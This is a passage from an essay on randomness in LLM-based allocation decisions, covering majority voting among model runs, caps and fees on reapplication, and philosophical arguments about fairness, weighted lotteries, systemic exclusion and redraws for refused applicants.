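Voting is more useful for an operator who only wants to separate good applications from bad ones. Suppose half of applicants are qualified, with p = 0.7, and half are unqualified, with p = 0.3. If each applicant gets one attempt, a majority vote of nine draws raises the qualified share of accepted applicants from 70% to 90%. If each gets ten attempts, the share falls to 61% with voting and 51% with single draws.

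In *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models*, Nassar, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a system that assigns billing codes to medical visits by taking the majority answer from three model runs. Doing the runs at the same time avoids delay, but using three triples the cost. Three votes are too few to make borderline decisions repeatable, although the researchers say their method ensures repeatable results. If the model gives one answer 30% of the time and another 70%, two separate decisions on the same visit disagree 42% of the time with single runs and 34% with majorities of three.

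The researchers break ties by picking the first answer in sorted order, and a rule like this can favour one side. If a system also allowed "unclear" as a verdict and sorted alphabetically, "accept" would win every tie. A repeatable code is also not necessarily correct. Two human experts disagreed on 56% of the 117 visits the researchers used for development.

Repeated votes help less when the judges make the same errors. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used published verdicts from eight language models that had judged whether answers to test questions were correct. He picked a judge at random for each vote and compared one vote with a majority of nine. On difficult science questions, nine votes reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly increased the acceptance of right ones. On mathematics questions, they raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7%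 to 53.4%, because voting amplifies the verdict that most judges give, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

An operator can also average scores instead of counting verdicts. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had a model compare successful and failed attempts at computer tasks. Averaging 16 rounds of scoring raised the share of pairs it ranked correctly from 74.7% to 77.4%, a small gain for 16 times as many runs. All these tests have right answers, unlike an application on which reasonable reviewers disagree.

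### Caps, waiting periods and fees

An operator can also keep making a new random decision on each application but limit the number of attempts. A cap of two gives an applicant with p = 0.3 a 51% chance of acceptance, and a cap of three gives 66%. Caps also reduce the advantage of applying repeatedly. If half of 1,000 such applicants apply once and the other half use both attempts allowed, the persistent half gets 63% of the acceptances, compared with 76% when it can try ten times. With the cap of two, total acceptances are about 405, well above the 300 the designers wanted.

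| Limit | Attempts in a year | Chance of success at p = 0.3 | People it burdens most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of two | 2 | 51% | Those who waste an attempt on an incomplete file |
| One attempt per quarter | 4 | 76% | Those who need the money soon |
| $50 per attempt, with $100 to spend | 2 | 51% | Those with little money |
| $50 per attempt, with $1,000 to spend | 20 | 99.9% | Few who can spend that much |

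The operator can easily reduce the harm from a cap on attempts by checking that a file is complete before making a draw and returning incomplete files without counting the attempt. As with the visa lottery, a cap works only if the operator can recognise the same person under another name or account.

A waiting period affects applicants unequally, even if it doesn't directly cost them money, because some can wait longer than others. Someone with rent due in three weeks gets one attempt under a quarterly limit, while someone with savings can keep applying for years. A long wait also needlessly delays people who could supply a missing document in five minutes. The operator could make an exception for new evidence, but would then have to decide what counts as new.

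A flat fee is a poor way to discourage repeated applications. If each attempt at a $1,000 grant has a 0.3 chance of success, its expected value is $300, so a fee high enough to stop the second attempt also stops the first. To discourage only repeat attempts, the operator has to make the first one free or cheap and charge more for later ones. Even then, a $50 charge may stop a poor applicant who has a good correction to make, but not a richer one who just wants another random draw. Waiving the charge for poor applicants helps, but Vigdor's findings on test retakes suggest that some applicants would still have more free time to reapply than others.

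None of these limits apply to private rehearsals on a copy of the model, and a strict cap makes such rehearsals more valuable. Consultants could sell them, which would restore some of the advantage for wealthier applicants that the cap was meant to remove.

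## Ethical arguments: should a refused applicant get another draw?

An operator that uses caps, fees or stored verdicts assumes that it may deny a refused applicant another draw. Whether that assumption is right depends on the reasons for deciding by chance at all. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asks when fairness requires a random choice among candidates for a scarce good. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) extend his theory to AI in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*.

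### Why fairness might call for chance

In Broome's theory, a person has a claim to a good if somebody owes it to them, for example because they need it or have earned it. Suppose two patients have equal claims to the only available kidney. A doctor who simply picks one overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives both a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of a claim the doctor may be unable to meet.

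If the claims are unequal, Broome weights the lottery by their strength. Jain, Creel and Wilson imagine two patients whose claims rest on their chances of survival, 0.51 and 0.49. Always choosing the stronger claim leaves the second patient with no chance of being selected because of a two-point difference. A weighted lottery gives them a 51% and a 49% chance of being selected.

When there are several places, Jain, Creel and Wilson fill them one at a time. In each round, person i wins with probability

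$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

where c_i is the strength of i's claim and the sum covers everyone still waiting. The winner leaves and the rest stay in for the next place. Each person has one entry. If two people had equal claims to a single grant but one of them held 50 entries, their chances would be 98% and 2%.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery will sometimes let a very weak claim beat a very strong one. In his example, one patient would die without a medicine and another would only lose a finger. Jain, Creel and Wilson respond by limiting the lottery to close cases. With 1,000 applicants and 250 places, one version gives 125 places to the strongest claims and fills the other 125 by lottery from the next 250 people. They tested it on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Picking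 the top quarter of predictions was right about 63% of the time, and filling half the places by lottery lowered this by only 0.8%.

The loss was small partly because the predictions were uncertain. A strong claim can look weak if the file leaves out relevant facts, or if the training data contain few similar people. A system with a fixed rule will then keep making the same mistake. Jain, Creel and Wilson therefore also propose training several models on different samples of the data and giving a chance to anyone ranked high enough by at least one model. With eleven models of one type, this put 32% of the places into a lottery and reduced accuracy by 0.2%.

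A distributionally pluralistic model may still use the wrong chances. In the running example, p = 0.3 is the share of reviewers who approve, including prejudiced ones, and doesn't measure the strength of the applicant's claim. Jain, Creel and Wilson reject ordinary human inconsistency as a substitute for a designed lottery, partly because social biases concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups.

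They also limit their argument to scarce goods. A court has to judge each defendant separately, and acquitting one does not prevent it from acquitting another. A patient who meets Medicare's criteria is in a similar position, so unlimited resubmission makes sense there as a way to correct mistakes, but not as a series of draws.

### The same people refused everywhere

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, a philosopher and a law professor, worry about many institutions making the same mistake about the same person. In their view, an employer who screens applicants by a silly criterion harms its own business but does not usually wrong the people it turns away, unless it has broken a promise or discriminated. Another employer will probably use a different criterion. But if every employer buys the same screening tool, a person it misjudges is turned away everywhere. Excluding somebody from a whole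 field of work needs a justification, which a silly criterion doesn't provide. Jain, Creel and Wilson cite a report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring vendor, HireVue.

Creel and Hellman suggest choosing at random, for each decision, among models that perform about equally well. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are the most qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer chooses between the two models at random, Juan and Alice both get some interviews.

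In the running example, five institutions that all gave the majority verdict would all refuse everyone with p = 0.3. If each institution made its own draw, only 16.8% of these applicants would fail at all five (0.7⁵). Jain, Creel and Wilson call the share of people who fail everywhere the systemic exclusion rate. In one of their simulations, a partial lottery that lowered expected accuracy by 2% cut this rate by more than 20% when there were at least three institutions. They are also concerned about exclusion over time, because an early success can make later ones more likely. For example, someone who gets medical treatment may then score better on a test of life expectancy that decides who gets the next treatment.

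Choosing among models cannot help a person whom every model misjudges. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that biases in the data can make all equally good models treat some qualified people as risky. In their example, ten candidates, six of them qualified, compete for five places. There are 60 ways to pick four qualified people and one unqualified person, but two equally good models recover only two of the 60. In their study of healthcare allocation, using a variety of such models still consistently excluded some people. An applicant with p = 0.001 would have only about a 5% chance of success in fifty independent draws, so this person needs somebody to notice the mistake.

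### One try against fifty

Suppose two applicants have identical files with p = 0.3. One can afford a single application and the other can afford fifty.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one acceptance, one try | Chance of at least one acceptance, up to fifty tries |
|---|---|---|
| One draw per person at one institution | 30% | 30% |
| One draw at each of five institutions, with a fee for each | 30% | 83.2% |
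| One draw at each of five institutions, with one free form for all | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Unlimited draws at one institution | 30% | over 99.9% |

Unlimited draws conflict with the reasons for holding a weighted lottery, because an applicant with a weaker claim can get a better chance than one with a stronger claim by applying more times. They can also violate OR-fairness, because people with identical files may apply different numbers of times and so have different chances of being accepted at least once.

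Henning points out in *From Choice to Chance?* that a lottery gives somebody a stated chance only if people treat the result as binding. So if an operator announces a 30% chance but allows redraws, that figure is accurate only for applicants who apply once. Henning also imagines a person who has lost a coin toss for rescue and hears that the authorities may hold a new draw with worse odds. That person would gladly accept. But every loser has the same reason to want another draw, so wanting one cannot show that fairness requires it. If the number of grants is fixed, a redraw also reduces someone else's chance.

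The argument about repeated exclusion better supports a draw at each institution. The number of institutions limits how many draws an applicant can buy, although the table shows that fees still matter. A free common application form would remove those fees.

The case is harder if one national program replaces the five institutions, because the same argument then seems to support five draws at a single institution. But five automatic draws at p = 0.3 are equivalent to one draw with an 83.2% chance of acceptance. An operator that thinks the program excludes too many people could accept more of them in a single draw, if it has the money. This would benefit everyone, including people who never think of reapplying.

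### When a stored refusal is unlucky or mistaken

With a verdict cache or a personal threshold, a refusal can last for years. Some refused applicants were just unlucky in the draw. The system read their files correctly, so they have had the chance that a fair lottery offers. But an applicant whose file was misread never had the right chance of being accepted.

Suppose the system overlooked a bank statement and set the probability of approval, p, at 0.1 instead of 0.6. Another draw at the uncorrected probability gives the refused applicant a 10% chance. If the operator corrects p and then draws again, the overall chance of approval across both draws is 64% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6), slightly more than the applicant should have had. If the operator corrects p but keeps the original random number, the overall chance is 60%.

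An appeal that examines reasons can make this correction. The reviewer compares what the system relied on with the file and the criteria, and says what went wrong. That finding may also help other people whose files the system misread in the same way. Appealing again without pointing to a new fact or error should make no difference. A new draw produces no finding about what went wrong, and an applicant who eventually succeeds by redrawing never learns whether the earlier refusals were mistaken.

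A request for a different reviewer can be either an appeal or a new draw. If the second reviewer may substitute a personal opinion, an appeal in the running example succeeds 30% of the time, which raises the overall chance of acceptance to 51% for people who appeal. A reviewer who can overturn a refusal only by identifying an error adds much less luck, but cannot help someone who was merely unlucky, because there is no error to find. The applicant also can't win by pointing to an identical file that succeeded, because every unlucky applicant with the same file could make that argument and the operator would end up accepting all of them.

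Appeals have the same one-sided bias as the bank officers' rechecking, because only refused applicants bring them. Checking a random sample of acceptances would catch some mistakes in applicants' favour. An applicant who can afford fifty tries can also pay someone to write a persuasive appeal. Making appeals free and short reduces that advantage but probably doesn't eliminate it.

New facts are the clearest reason to reopen a case, since they can change the strength of the claim. An expiry date on refusals is harder to defend, because it gives another draw to people whose cases have not changed. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, offers a reason to have one anyway. He imagines two 50-year-olds competing for a good, and an official who decides by looking up the lottery numbers they received when applying to university decades earlier. Their chances were equal in that lottery,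 but Spiekermann thinks the loser still has a complaint, because a loser deserves to hear, truthfully, that they could easily have won. A different number would have sent this loser to another city and into another life, so the winner would hardly have been the same person.

A threshold that an operator kept for life could prompt a similar complaint, at least if an early refusal had shaped the applicant's later life. Jain, Creel and Wilson's concern about exclusion over time also supports a new draw in each funding round. To avoid favouring people with the energy to reapply, the operator could automatically enter every refused applicant who still qualifies.

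### Identical applicants, different results

Limiting each person to one draw prevents resampling, but one applicant may get $1,000 while another with the same file gets nothing. Some writers accept this because both had the same chance beforehand. Henning quotes the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, who say that an equal lottery divides an otherwise indivisible good by giving each person an equal share of the probability. He also quotes Saunders, who considers a chance of a benefit a benefit in itself, because almost everyone would rather have a chance than none. Creel and Hellman reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They think an employer or lender who treats similar applicants differently may frustrate them but does not wrong them merely by doing so. A public agency arguably owes people more consistency than a private lender does.

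On Broome's own theory, as Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, a lottery is always second best because it gives people with equal claims equal chances but unequal results. Giving the good to nobody would be perfectly fair. In the running example, refusing all 1,000 applicants would treat them equally, as the majority verdict does. Broome does not conclude that one should always withhold the good, because the benefit of handing it out can outweigh the unfairness. Piller describes children who would rather give up a family outing than see a sibling win the draw for where to go. On Broome's theory, the children have a point about fairness, and so does an applicant who loses the draw, even if the operator was right to hold it.

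Henning doubts that the chance compensates the loser. He compares it to giving everyone in a hungry group a can opener when there is only one can of food. The opener is useless to everyone who doesn't get the can. He makes a similar point about the time before the draw, using a rescuer who can save only one of two people and has already written down a name. If neither person knows whose name it is, neither has a reason to pay for a coin toss instead. Henning concludes that nobody has shown a moral duty to hold lotteries, although they can be a practical way to decide. If he is right, an operator cannot answer the loser's complaint by saying that everyone had an equal chance.

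Spiekermann defends lotteries but agrees that equal chances beforehand are not enough. By his standard, an operator should be able to tell a refused applicant that reviewers disagree about such cases, that the system made a draw, and that the applicant would have succeeded with a slightly different draw. The operator could not honestly say that the application was judged too weak when someone with an identical file had succeeded.

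Philosophers who defend lotteries also generally assume, as Spiekermann notes, that the good can't sensibly be divided. Money is easy to divide, so instead of giving $1,000 to 300 of the 1,000 applicants, an operator could give $300 to each. Equal claims would then get equal results, and resubmitting the same file would gain nothing. But $300 may be useless to someone who needs $1,000 for a deposit, and some goods, such as visas, can't be divided at all.
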